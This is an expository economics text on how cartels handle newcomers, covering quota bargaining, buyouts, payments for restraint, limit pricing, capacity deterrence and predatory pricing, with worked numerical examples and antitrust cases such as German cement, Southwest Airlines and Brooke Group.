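A cartel that divides up sales has to decide how much a newcomer may sell. In *The discontent cartel member and cartel collapse*, Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2015) found that cartels commonly give members the same shares they had before colluding. The vitamin A and E cartels used 1988 shares, and the citric acid cartel used average sales over the previous three years. A newcomer has no past sales to go by, so it has to bargain for its share. If it has a large new plant, it has a reason to demand a large share.

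Even an existing member can outgrow its quota. Sewon was the fourth-largest producer of lysine, an additive for animal feed, and had a quota of 33,500 tons in 1992. By late 1994 the other members were proposing 39,000 tons for 1995, but Sewon was expanding and wanted 50,000. It left the quota scheme and offered to cooperate only on prices.

A firm may also accept a small share at first and cheat later. In one of Harrington and colleagues' examples, four members share the market equally, and each values a pound in the next period at 70p. If the cartel's total profit is 1 per period, staying loyal is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.83, to each member. A member that could supply 60 per cent of the market would gain 0.6 by cheating, so it stays loyal. One that could supply 90 per cent would gain 0.9, so it cheats unless demand is about to grow; if demand grew by a quarter, loyalty would be worth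 1.04. The large firm therefore joins, waits to see whether the market grows, and undercuts the others if it doesn't. The other members admit it because they don't know its capacity.

Harrington and colleagues think something like this ended the German cement cartel. One member, Readymix, reportedly invested about €600 million in a plant near Berlin, expecting demand to grow after reunification. By 1999 the plant made up 40 per cent of Readymix's German capacity, but demand for cement was falling. In November 2001 Readymix announced that its concrete subsidiaries would switch from other members' cement to its own. They began switching in February 2002, and the cartel collapsed.

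The Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel of the 1880s, took in newcomers. Its members carried grain and other freight east from Chicago, and when new lines joined, the cartel reallocated the shares of traffic. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested weekly records from 1880 to 1886 and concluded that the cartel had switched between collusion and price wars.

The newcomers may have made those price wars more likely. Vasconcelos (2004), in *Entry Effects on Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compares cartels that break up when a firm enters with cartels that accommodate it. In the model, cooperation is less stable when entry is cheap and when members accommodate the newcomer. The railway data fit this, since the cartel was less stable when it had more members. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee,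 1880-1886*, also found that entry helped explain cuts in the official rate made while ice kept ships off the Great Lakes. But Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, attribute the unstable periods to unexpected shocks in commodity markets. Too few new lines entered in those six years to determine how much of the instability they caused.

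Established firms that expect to share a cartel with a newcomer may earn more by competing until it enters. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* gives two conditions: competition must delay the newcomer, and each of two competing firms must earn more than each of three colluding ones. The second condition is easy to meet. With demand of 200 − P and a unit cost of 40, two firms that compete by choosing quantities earn about 2,840 each, compared with about 2,130 each for three firms that share the monopoly profit.

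### Buying the newcomer out

A cartel that buys an entrant doesn't have to agree on the entrant's share, but Rasmusen (1988) showed in *Entry for Buyout* that buying entrants also gives other firms a reason to enter.

Suppose a market is worth 100 to a cartel that has it to itself. If a newcomer enters and competes, each makes 30, for a total of 60. Buying the newcomer out restores the 100, a gain of 40. If they split that gain evenly, the cartel pays the newcomer 50, which is the 30 it could have earned by competing plus half of the 40.

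Suppose it costs 45 to enter. A firm that expected to compete would lose 15, so it would stay out. A firm that expected the cartel to buy it would make a profit of 5, so it would enter in order to sell itself. The cartel might want to announce that it never buys rivals, but this would be hard to believe, because once the firm has entered, the cartel ends up with 50 if it buys the firm and 30 if it refuses.

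Threatening a price war doesn't necessarily help. Let M be the value of the market to the cartel alone, and let I and E be what the cartel and the entrant would earn as competitors. An even split gives a price of

E + (M − I − E)/2 = (M + E − I)/2.

If a price war would cut both sides' earnings from 30 to 10, the buyout price stays at 50, because both lose the same amount. A war that hurt the cartel more than the entrant would raise the buyout price. The cartel gains from the threat only if the entrant would lose more than the cartel. For example, if the entrant would earn nothing in a price war and the cartel would earn 30, the buyout price falls to 35, which no longer covers the entry cost of 45.

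Rasmusen (1999), in *Entry*, works through a fuller example in which firms build capacity before they sell. Demand is 100 − P, each unit costs 10 to make and another 10 in capacity, and a firm that stays in the market has a fixed cost of 601. If a rival has to compete, an established firm with 40 units of capacity can ignore it, since the rival would lose 1. If buyouts are possible, the rival builds 30 units of capacity for 300 and sells itself to the established firm for 712.

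| | No buyouts | Buyouts |
|---|---|---|
| Price to buyers | 60 | 55 |
| Established firm's profit | 999 | 412 |
| Entrant's profit | 0 | 412 |
| Buyers' gain from the market | 800 | 1,012.5 |

Customers do slightly better than they would if buyouts were impossible, even though the buyout removes the only competitor. The established firm foresees the entrant and builds 30 units of capacity, so it owns 60 after the buyout. Because that capacity is already paid for, it sells 45 units rather than 40. With other numbers, the cost of the unused capacity could outweigh this benefit to customers.

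In the simpler example, buying two newcomers at 50 each would use up the whole 100. A cartel that knew a second was coming would not pay 50 for the first. Buying the first would leave the cartel and that newcomer only 50 to share, because the cartel would still have to pay 50 for the second. They can earn 60 between them by competing, so no price would suit both, at least if their competition would keep the second firm out. The first firm can then expect only 30 and does not enter. Only a firm that the cartel believed to be the last could still get 50. Rasmusen likewise argues that having many potential entrants makes entry for buyout harder for each.

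Rasmusen also found that the presence of several established firms can discourage entry for buyout. A likely reason is that they all benefit when one of them buys out a rival. If five members share the market equally, buying the newcomer raises their joint profit from 30 to 100, a gain of 14 each. The newcomer won't sell for less than 30, so no member would buy it alone, and they have to agree on how to share the price.

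According to The Irish Times' *German cement firms face fines of €660m over price-fixing*, investigators found that German cement producers began buying rival cement works in the 1970s simply to close them, and kept doing so in the east after reunification. HeidelbergCement, the market leader, rejected most of the charges. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2003), fined six manufacturers a total of about €660 million. When HeidelbergCement then tried to buy Readymix, the authority blocked the purchase. A cartel can usually hide a quota more easily than the purchase of a large competitor.

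### Paying for restraint

The cement cartel also faced cheap imports from eastern Europe, and it couldn't buy every plant there. *Rent sharing to control noncartel supply in the German cement market* (Harrington, Hüschelrath and Laitenberger, 2018) examines claims that the cartel had paid to keep these imports out. The money went to traders who might otherwise have bought foreign cement, rather than to the foreign producers. A cartel member would deliver cement straight from its plant to the customer but let a trader issue the invoice and charge a fee.

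To see why this could pay, suppose cement sells for €75 a tonne and costs a cartel member €35 to make. A trader who can import it for €68 makes €7 a tonne. If the member pays the trader just over €7 a tonne to sell the member's cement instead, it still makes nearly €33 on each sale it would otherwise have lost, and it doesn't have to cut its price to anyone else. If the nearest foreign plant were far enough away that imports cost €80, the trader would pose no threat and the member would pay nothing.

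The study's theory therefore predicts more of these payments where a foreign plant is close and where more eastern European capacity is outside the cartel's control. The sales records supported both predictions. This makes the claims from testimony in a private lawsuit more credible, but it doesn't measure how much foreign cement the payments kept out. Imports peaked in the mid-1990s and then fell, but German demand for cement was also falling by the end of the decade.

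*The East German Cement Cartel* argues that the cartel never worked in eastern Germany. It finds no structural change in demand when the cartel ended, and suggests that Polish and Czech imports and some medium-sized German producers had kept the market competitive. Hüschelrath and Veith, who looked at German producers more widely, found that cement became cheaper after the collapse, so the cartel may have raised prices elsewhere even if it failed in the east.

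### When newcomers keep coming

A cartel can absorb newcomers most easily when there are few of them and entry is expensive. If the fixed cost in the first example were 30 a year instead of 10, entry would stop at three firms, and three firms can reach an agreement and watch one another more easily than ten can. The cartel also needs newcomers that will keep to the deal. Courts don't usually enforce an illegal quota, and the founder of a firm that the cartel has bought may use the money to start another. (A newcomer that shared the members' aims might need less persuading.)

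A steady stream of newcomers strains all three methods. Each new member reopens the bargaining over shares, which Levenstein and Suslow found often broke cartels up. Buyouts cost more with each arrival unless the cartel refuses to pay. Payments for restraint also add up, because the cartel has to keep paying earlier recipients. If a cartel made a profit of 100 a year and each year had to start paying one more trader 5 a year, the payments would take half its profit after ten years and all of it after twenty. Word of the payments would probably attract more traders.

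The cartel can admit the first few newcomers and turn the rest away. This protects the members' shares, but the rejected firms can still sell as much as they like. If they can expand easily, their sales will reduce the cartel's markup.

It can also threaten a price war, and the prospect of many newcomers makes that threat more believable. In another of Rasmusen's examples, a monopolist with branches in many towns earns 100 in a town that nobody enters, 50 if it shares the town with an entrant, and nothing if it fights. Fighting one entrant costs it 50, but it earns 50 more in every town that later entrants avoid as a result, so the fight is profitable if it keeps two of them away.

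Fighting newcomers with a price war is harder for a cartel than for a single monopolist, because every member has to accept losses. Vasconcelos's *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* shows that the prospect of newcomers can also weaken the agreement before any of them arrive. If the price war that follows cheating would also delay the next entrant, the punishment is milder and members have more reason to cheat.

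## Can a cartel keep newcomers out before they arrive?

A cartel that keeps newcomers out doesn't have to share its profit with them, buy them out or pay them to hold back. One way to try is limit pricing, keeping the price low enough that entry looks unprofitable. The economist Joe Bain developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s.

Suppose the price is 100 − Q, where Q is total output, and every firm can make a unit for 20. The incumbent, meaning the firm or cartel already in the market, earns the most by selling 40 units at 60, for a profit of 1,600. One newcomer could enter by paying 100.

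If the newcomer expects the incumbent to keep selling q units, it maximizes its profit by selling (80 − q)/2 units. It then earns (80 − q)²/4 before the cost of entry. When q is 60, it earns 100, which only covers the cost of entry, so it gains nothing by entering. The incumbent can therefore keep the newcomer out by selling 60 units at a price of 40, and still earn 1,200.

### Why a low price may deter nobody

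The newcomer will sell at the price after it enters, which may be quite different from the price before. If it enters and sells 10 units while the incumbent still sells 60, the price drops to 30 and the incumbent earns 600. If the incumbent cuts its output to 35 instead, it earns 1,225. Once both firms have adjusted to each other, each sells about 26.7 units at a price of 46.7 and earns about 711. A newcomer that foresees this will pay the 100 to enter, and the incumbent will have given up 400 without keeping it out.

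Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, associate this objection with the Chicago School of economics. On this view, a firm that cuts its price before it has to loses money without gaining anything later.

So a low price can deter entry only if something connects it with what happens afterwards. Wilson (1987), in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, describes two such connections. Durable investments can irreversibly change a firm's costs and so commit it to behaving in a certain way. Prices and advertising have less lasting effects, but a newcomer can learn something from them.

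### Building the plant in advance

In 1977 Michael Spence argued that an incumbent could keep newcomers out by holding idle capacity and threatening to use it if anyone entered. Avinash Dixit objected that the incumbent would not want to carry out this threat once a newcomer had arrived, according to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business.

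Dixit answered in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) that the incumbent can still use its earlier decisions to change what a newcomer expects. Suppose the whole unit cost of 20 is the cost of building plant, and running the plant is free. The incumbent builds enough for 40 units, as it would if it had no rivals. After entry, making those 40 units costs it nothing more, so it has less reason to cut back. It keeps selling 40, the newcomer sells 20, and the newcomer earns 400 instead of 711. If entry cost 500, this plant would keep the newcomer out without reducing the incumbent's profit.

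If entry costs only 100, building plant is not enough to keep a newcomer out. The incumbent could build enough plant to make 60 units, but if a newcomer entered and sold 10, the incumbent would earn most by making 45 and leaving the rest of its plant idle. To commit itself to making 60, it would need something more binding, such as long-term contracts to supply its customers.

Unused capacity can still be useful under other assumptions. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) models an incumbent and a newcomer that build capacity in turn and then compete on price. An incumbent that keeps the newcomer out may hold some capacity that it never uses.

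### When exclusion stops paying

Now assume the incumbent can commit to any output. If it accommodates the newcomer, its best output is 40. The newcomer then sells 20, the price is 40 and the incumbent earns 800. To exclude the newcomer, the incumbent has to sell 80 − 2√F units, where F is the cost of entry.

| Cost of entry | Output that excludes | Price if it excludes | Profit if it excludes | Profit if it accommodates |
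|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 36 | 68 | 32 | 816 | 800 |
| 25 | 70 | 30 | 700 | 800 |

At an entry cost of 400, the incumbent can ignore the newcomer and charge its monopoly price. As entry gets cheaper, the incumbent must produce more to keep the newcomer out, and it earns less. Below an entry cost of about 34, it earns more by letting the newcomer in. OPEC made a similar choice between accommodating shale companies and squeezing them, although those companies were already producing.

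Buyers can pay more when deterrence ends. They pay 32 when entry costs 36, because the incumbent still deters the newcomer. When entry costs 25, the incumbent stops trying to keep the newcomer out and the price returns to 40.

That happens because there is only one newcomer to let in. If ten firms were waiting, the incumbent would earn only about 145 by sharing the market with all of them, so it would keep excluding them until entry cost less than about 1. At that point, it would have to charge about 22, barely above its costs, to keep them out. With many potential entrants, an incumbent can still deter entry when entry is very cheap, but it makes little profit by doing so.

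### A low price as evidence of low costs

A newcomer often doesn't know how cheaply the incumbent can produce. *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that limit pricing can then make sense even if the newcomer is fully rational.

Suppose the same market lasts for two years. The incumbent's unit cost is either 20 or 10, and only the incumbent knows which. A newcomer with a unit cost of 20 can pay 600 to enter in the second year, when both firms will learn each other's costs. It would earn 711 against a high-cost incumbent but 544 against a low-cost one, so it wants to enter only if the incumbent's cost is high.

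Without the threat of entry, a low-cost incumbent would charge 55 and a high-cost one 60. But the high-cost incumbent could also charge 55. It would lose only 25 in the first year, and if the newcomer were fooled into staying out, it would earn 1,600 in the second year instead of 711. The newcomer therefore can't conclude from a price of 55 that the incumbent has low costs.

A newcomer can infer from a price of 30 that the incumbent has low costs. A high-cost incumbent would lose 900 by charging that price, slightly more than the 889 it could gain at most by keeping the newcomer out. A low-cost incumbent would lose 625 but protect 914 of later profit, so it is willing to cut its price.

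In this outcome the newcomer enters exactly when it would have if it had known the costs all along, so no high-cost incumbent escapes competition. Buyers also get a year of low prices. But if the newcomer thinks that fewer than a third of incumbents have high costs, high-cost and low-cost incumbents can both charge 55, and the newcomer stays out because it can't tell them apart. Roberts and Milgrom concluded that entry may be less likely, equally likely or more likely than it would be if newcomers knew everything.

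*Dynamic limit pricing* finds that limit pricing becomes harder to sustain as the horizon lengthens or the firms grow more patient. A high-cost incumbent with many years of profit at stake has more to gain by copying a low price, so a low-cost incumbent has to cut its price further to prove that its costs are low.

### Letting the fringe grow slowly

So far the newcomer has either entered or stayed out. Many cartels face a fringe that grows a little each year, faster when the price is high. Gaskins (1971), in an earlier paper also called *Dynamic limit pricing*, asked how quickly a dominant seller should let that happen. He assumed that outsiders' sales grow at the rate

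K × (p − p̄),

where p is the price, p̄ is what a unit costs the outsiders, and K measures how fast they respond. A higher price brings in more profit today, but it also creates rivals that will take sales in every later year.

For example, suppose buyers want 100 − p units a year at price p, and a unit costs the cartel 20 to make and the outsiders 40. Each year, the outsiders' annual sales rise by 0.1 units for every 1 that the price is above 40. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and the cartel starts with the whole market. It could maximize each year's profit, follow the price path that Gaskins worked out, or charge 40 from the start so that no outsider ever grows.

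| | Starting price | Outsiders' eventual yearly sales | Value of the cartel's profits today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest profit each year | 60 | 40 | 11,300 |
| Gaskins's path | 47 | 20 | 12,500 |
| No growth outside | 40 | 0 | 12,000 |

The price ends up at 40 in every case. Cherry (2000), in *The Dominant Firm Model Revisited*, likewise finds that a dominant firm that looks only at short-run profit reaches its limit price in the long run. In the example, a cartel that does this is left with 20 sales a year. A cartel on Gaskins's path keeps 40 sales a year, because it gave up some profit early on to slow the outsiders down. If the outsiders responded twice as fast, the cartel would do best to charge 40 from the first day.

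In Gaskins's model, outsiders look only at the current price. Berck and Perloff (1987), in *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe*, thought this unreasonable and assumed that outsiders foresee future prices. They kept his other assumptions, including that the dominant firm can commit to its future prices in advance. With straight-line demand, the firm in their model drives every outsider out. If there are few outsiders, it starts with a high price. It then prices below their costs, but not below its own, before returning to the limit price.

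In one example, about 50 short-sighted outsiders survive indefinitely. There are never more than 21 outsiders with foresight, and all have left after 298 periods. They enter more slowly because they know low prices are coming, so the dominant firm gains by announcing its plans. In another calculation, foresight among the outsiders raises the value of the dominant firm's profits from $7,354 to $9,472 and the value of the outsiders' profits from $141 to $212. Buyers' gains from the market fall from $8,870 to $5,715.

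A real dominant firm might struggle to make such an announcement believable because, like OPEC, it would be tempted to break its plan later. It might also let some rivals survive for legal reasons. Berck and Perloff cite a survey showing that American courts commonly found monopoly power when a firm's market share was above 70 per cent, but rarely when it was below 50.

### Who pays to keep newcomers out?

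When a newcomer stays away, every cartel member benefits, including those that did nothing to keep it away. Suppose a cartel has five members, and a lobbying campaign that costs 100 would keep a newcomer out and raise each member's profit by 40. The members would gain 200 between them, but none would pay 100 on its own to gain 40. Unless they agree to share the cost, the newcomer will enter the market.

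Larger firms have less opportunity to let others pay for keeping newcomers out. Das Varma and DeStefano (2022) show that a merger between incumbents can therefore increase their spending on deterrence and make entry less likely. They criticise merger reviewers for considering whether a market is profitable enough to attract newcomers but not whether the merged firm would put up new barriers.

Yet firms don't always do too little to keep newcomers out. In *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, Gilbert and Vives (1986) found that incumbents acting independently did not underinvest in deterrence, and might even prevent entry when they would all earn more by allowing it.

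This can happen in the earlier market. Suppose two incumbents each commit to an output, and entry costs 25. They must produce 70 units in total to keep the newcomer out. If each produces 35, the price is 30 and each earns 350. If they let the newcomer in, each produces about 26.7 units and earns 356, slightly more than by keeping it out.

The two incumbents still keep the newcomer out. If one made 26.7 units, the other could raise output to 43.3, keep the newcomer out and earn 433. When each makes 35, neither wants to cut back, because the newcomer would then enter and the firm that cut back would earn at most 253. A single incumbent facing the same newcomer would let it in and earn 800.

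Neither of the two incumbents wants to leave deterrence to the other, because the output that deters the newcomer also earns them money. A lobbying campaign or an idle factory earns nothing by itself, so firms are more tempted to let others pay for it. Even when output is the deterrent, firms may do too little to deter entry if their products differ enough.

Unlike these two firms, a cartel makes its profit by holding output down. It can deter entry with a high output only by relaxing the quotas that keep its price up. It could keep idle plant as a deterrent instead, but whoever owned the plant would be tempted to cheat by using it to exceed their quota.

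Signals also work differently with several incumbents. In *Oligopoly Limit Pricing*, Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey (1991) assumed that every incumbent knows the industry's costs and that the newcomer sees the price each one charges. The incumbents in this model choose their prices separately and cannot coordinate a deception, so they charge their normal prices. A cartel that already agrees on its prices might be able to coordinate one.

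### What airlines did when Southwest approached

Researchers can rarely observe a threat of entry separately from entry itself. Goolsbee and Syverson found a way to do so with Southwest Airlines, a low-fare American carrier that expanded rapidly in the 1990s and early 2000s. Once Southwest operated at both ends of a route it did not yet fly, it had an 18.5 per cent chance of starting to fly the route in any given quarter, about 70 times the chance when it operated at only one end.

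They followed fares on 704 routes that Southwest threatened in this way between 1993 and 2004. By the time Southwest was operating at both airports, the major airlines' fares were 17 per cent lower than they had been two to three years earlier. After Southwest began flying the route, they eventually fell to 29 per cent below the same starting level, so more than half of the fall came before Southwest entered.

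Falling costs at the airports don't explain much of this. When Goolsbee and Syverson adjusted for the same airlines' fares on other routes from the same airports, the early fall was still 15 per cent. The airlines also didn't cut fares at neighbouring airports. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago Midway, for instance, fares on the equivalent route from O'Hare did not clearly change.

The airlines' motive is less certain. If they had been following Spence and Dixit, they should have added capacity, but there was no statistically significant increase in seats or flights, and their planes became fuller instead.

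Goolsbee and Syverson also looked at 223 routes that Southwest began flying as soon as it arrived at a new airport. Southwest had announced these routes in advance, so a fare cut could hardly have kept it away. Fares on these routes did not fall significantly before it arrived, which suggests that the airlines cut fares elsewhere in the hope of deterring it. But the data were too limited to rule out equal cuts on both kinds of route. The airlines may instead have wanted to win the loyalty of their best customers before Southwest could compete for them.

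If the airlines were trying to deter Southwest, they mostly failed. By the end of 2004, Southwest was flying 533 of the 704 routes, about three quarters. It might have entered some of the others later, and nobody knows how many of the 704 it would have entered if fares had stayed high.

In *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing*, Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge (2020) model an incumbent that repeatedly uses its price to signal how profitable entry would be. This repeated signaling leads to large price cuts, whereas the earlier work on long horizons had suggested that limit pricing would become harder to sustain. When they calibrated the model to the airline industry, it predicted a pattern of cuts across routes similar to the one that Southwest's threat of entry produced. Limit pricing is therefore a plausible explanation for the cuts, though the model's fit doesn't rule out every other motive.

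### Chemical companies rarely built plant to deter entry

Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, examined 38 chemical products and found that incumbents rarely built excess capacity in advance to keep newcomers out. Incumbents and entrants generally invested similarly. The chemical industry seems a good place to look for this kind of deterrence because its plants are expensive and hard to put to other uses.

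Gilbert and Lieberman (1987), in *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, studied 24 chemical products and found that when one firm expanded, the others temporarily became less likely to expand. A firm that moved first could avoid building a plant at the same time as its rivals, but it did not gain a lasting increase in market share.

Dominant incumbents rarely built plant in advance to keep newcomers out, but they responded more strongly after one had arrived. In *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), Lieberman compared incumbents' reactions across 39 products. Where a few firms dominated, they invested faster after a newcomer entered but cut back when another established firm expanded. He found no such difference in less concentrated industries.

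## Does it pay to drive out rivals with a price war?

Limit pricing comes too late once a newcomer has arrived. The cartel can then try predation, which means accepting losses to drive out a rival in the hope of higher profits later. Economists call earning those losses back recoupment. A firm that cares about profit will start a price war only if it expects to gain more afterwards than it gives up at the start (Kaplow 2024).

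A cartel with much lower costs than its rivals can drive them out without losing money, so it has no losses to recoup later. OPEC could have made money in 2014 at a price that shut down most shale companies, because its oil cost so much less to produce. It is doubtful that a price war pays when the cartel's costs are no lower than its rival's.

### The Chicago critique

For decades the usual example of predation was Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller built into a near-monopoly of American oil refining. According to the usual story, it cut prices below cost in one place after another until its competitors gave up. Aaron Director, of the University of Chicago, predicted on logic alone that Standard had never used this method systematically. His colleague John McGee doubted that and went through a trial record of more than 11,000 pages to check.

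McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, came to agree with Director. To push the price down, a predator has to serve the customers it attracts, so it sells more at a loss than its victims do. If it has three quarters of the market and the same unit costs as everyone else, it loses three times as much as all its rivals combined. The rivals can also close temporarily, leave the predator with all the unprofitable business, and reopen when the price recovers. Even if they go bankrupt, their plants survive, and somebody will buy and restart them once that is profitable. High prices after the war also attract new firms. McGee thought it would be cheaper to buy the rivals without a price war, since the monopoly profits would then begin at once.

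The trial record seemed to support him. Standard had acquired 123 refineries, mostly by agreement. Among the sellers of oil products, McGee found fewer than ten small dealers whose sale or disappearance might have been connected to price cuts. One firm that complained of an attack, Hisgen Brothers, raised its share of the oil business in Springfield, Massachusetts, from 21 to 30 per cent within a year.

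Dalton and Esposito (2007) re-examined the same record in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* and disputed McGee's reading of it. But McGee's logic has had more influence than his account of Standard Oil. In 1981 Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, used similar reasoning to argue that courts had no good reason to take predation seriously, as Edlin (2001) recounts.

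### Earning the losses back

Suppose a cartel sells 80 units a period and a rival sells 20, and both have the same unit cost. The cartel cuts the price to 5 below that cost, so it loses 400 a period and the rival loses 100. If the rival gives up after four periods, the cartel will have lost 1,600.

Suppose the cartel then gains 500 a period from having the market to itself. It needs 3.2 periods (1,600/500) without a competitor to break even. If a new rival arrives every two periods, the cartel gains only 1,000 before it has to fight again, and each round leaves it 600 worse off.

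This calculation understates how long the cartel needs to recover its losses, because it leaves out what the cartel could have earned by tolerating the rival. If that was 200 a period, each period of war costs the cartel 600, and it needs 4.8 quiet periods instead of 3.2. Interest also lengthens the recovery, because the losses come before the gains. At 10 per cent a period, the original losses of 400 a period take 4.9 quiet periods to recover.

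If the rival gave up after one period, the war would cost the cartel only 400, and two quiet periods would then bring in 1,000. Leaving aside interest and the profit from tolerating the rival, a price war pays if the quiet afterward lasts more than 0.8 times as long as the war. The cartel therefore needs rivals to give up quickly and new ones to be slow to enter.

### The critique becomes law

American courts adopted this reasoning in two cases. In the first, the television maker Zenith and another company accused Japanese manufacturers of selling below cost in the United States for about two decades to drive American firms out. In *Matsushita Elec. Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that because the claim was implausible, it needed stronger evidence than usual to go to trial. After those two decades, Zenith and RCA still had the two largest shares of the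 market.

The Court quoted a later article by Easterbrook, who calculated that the cartel would have to last at least 30 years to recover its losses. Interest makes such losses much harder to recover. A group that lost $1 million a year for 15 years, at 10 per cent interest, would have about $32 million to recover. An extra profit of $3 million a year would never be enough, because the yearly interest would exceed it.

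The Court thought predation even harder for a group than for a single firm. Members have to agree on who will bear the losses, and each would prefer to sell little at the low price and let the others drive out the rivals. If they all hold back, there are too few cheap goods to meet demand, so the intended victims can keep selling at the normal price. The Court also pointed out that Zenith could not claim damages for an ordinary conspiracy to raise prices, because it would have profited from the higher prices.

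In the second case, Liggett had introduced generic cigarettes at about 30 per cent below the price of branded ones, and Brown & Williamson responded with large rebates on its own generics. Liggett argued that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices, which would protect profits on branded cigarettes. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court tripled and then set aside. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision to set the award aside.

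Since then, a plaintiff has had to show that the predator priced below an appropriate measure of its cost and had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. A judge can dismiss a case if the market is easy to enter. The Court also noted that Brown & Williamson would have borne the losses alone, while every cigarette company, including Liggett, would have shared the later gains. If a firm with a tenth of an industry's sales spends 10 on disciplining a rival, the industry has to gain 100 before that firm breaks even.

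Plaintiffs have filed hundreds of predatory pricing claims under these rules, according to Crane (2005), but hardly any have succeeded. John Kirkwood found in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022) that no plaintiff had won an injunction or triple damages for over a generation. These failures are weak evidence of how often predation happens, because the courts began by assuming that it was rare. Hemphill and Weiser point out that the Court in *Brooke Group* had no opportunity to consider modern theories of recoupment. The Court first voted the other way, but Justice Kennedy then changed his mind.

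### Cutting off a rival's money

McGee assumed that lenders would fund a sound firm through a price war. Posner (1979), in *The Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis*, allowed an exception for victims without equal access to capital. In 1990 Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein explained why even a well-run firm might lack that access.

Suppose a firm has to borrow every year, and its bank can't tell whether a poor result comes from bad luck, bad management or an owner who has pocketed the money. To protect itself, the bank refuses a new loan whenever the firm fails to repay the last one. This encourages the owner to repay, but it also gives a competitor a way to destroy the firm. If a price war raises the chance of a bad year from 20 to 80 per cent, the firm is 60 percentage points more likely to lose its loan. A competitor that would gain 1,000 from the firm's exit could then spend up to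 600 on the war without expecting to lose money.

The bank could promise to keep lending through bad years. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) cites work showing that such long-term agreements sometimes protect an entrant. But they also weaken the bank's threat to stop lending, which made the owner repay.

A price war against a newcomer can be cheap, as a case from Sacramento described in *Predatory Pricing* (Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, 2000) shows. The cable television company there served a market of 400,000 homes when a newcomer began to build a rival network in one district. The incumbent cut its price only in that district, offering some customers basic service for $1 a month and giving free colour televisions to people who had signed up with the newcomer. The newcomer reached only 170 homes, left after a few months and lost most of the $6 million it had invested. In an internal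 memo, someone at the incumbent wrote of sending a message to the newcomer's bankers.

The campaign cost about $1 million, and the incumbent estimated that it avoided losses of $16.5 million a year. On those figures, it paid for itself in about three weeks. McGee's point that the larger seller loses more did not apply, because the incumbent could charge its usual price everywhere else. The two sides settled during the trial, so no court decided how much the price cuts contributed to the newcomer's exit.

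A price war can also stop a newcomer from finding out whether its product would sell. In an example by Bolton and colleagues, a new product has a 30 per cent chance of earning $50,000 and a 70 per cent chance of earning $10,000, and launching it costs $30,000. The expected earnings are $22,000, so the firm would not launch it without testing demand first. A $5,000 trial in one city would reveal the demand and is worth running because it offers a 30 per cent chance of a $20,000 profit. If the incumbent cuts its price sharply in that city, the firm can't learn the demand from the trial and may give up.

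Something like this may have happened in the 1970s, when Procter & Gamble tested its Folger coffee in a few eastern American cities. General Foods sold its Maxwell House coffee there below its variable cost for a year or more, at times for less than the price of the unroasted beans. The Federal Trade Commission eventually ruled the pricing lawful.

### One fight may deter many entrants

Rasmusen's monopolist with branches in many towns could profit from fighting one entrant if that kept two others away. Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this strategy is harder to justify than it sounds.

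In a simple model, a similar chain has shops in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. The chain earns 100 in a town that nobody enters, 40 if it shares the town and nothing if it fights. A competitor gains 10 if the chain shares and loses 10 if the chain fights. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares, and the competitor enters. Fighting in the 19th town would not deter that last competitor, so the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the 19th competitor can foresee this. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights, a result known as the chain-store paradox.

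Milgrom and Roberts (1981) showed in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that predation can be rational if newcomers are slightly unsure what sort of firm they face. Suppose each competitor sees a one-in-ten chance that this chain always fights, perhaps because its owner enjoys it. In the last town only such a chain would fight, so the competitor stays out only if it thinks that chance is at least one half. One town earlier, an ordinary chain may also fight, to pass for one that always does. That can double the chance of a fight, so a suspicion of one in four is enough to keep the competitor out. The suspicion needed halves again with each earlier town, to one in eight and then one in sixteen. One in ten is more than one in sixteen, so the first 17 competitors all stay out without a fight.

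Bolton and colleagues add that the paradox also disappears if there is no definite last period, as in most real markets.

The cartel can recoup the cost of a price war more easily if the war gives it a reputation that deters later rivals. A war costing 1,600 was a bad investment when a new rival arrived every two periods. If the war deters the next rival, the cartel has four periods without one and earns 2,000. But if we also count interest and the 200 a period the cartel could have earned by tolerating the first rival, the war would have to deter four rivals to pay off.

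Some newcomers will be easier to scare off than others. Areeda and Turner, two law professors, thought a reputation for predation might deter small firms but not those with resources equal to the predator's.

The early American telephone industry provides some evidence that reputation matters. In the mid-1890s, Dane County Telephone began competing with the Bell System in Madison, Wisconsin, charging half of Bell's previous price. Bell cut its rates to a quarter of their original level and gave some customers free service. Even so, Dane County had 2,500 subscribers in the city after ten years, compared with Bell's 900. But it earned too little to raise money for long-distance lines, and after 13 years it sold out to Bell for less than its shareholders had invested.

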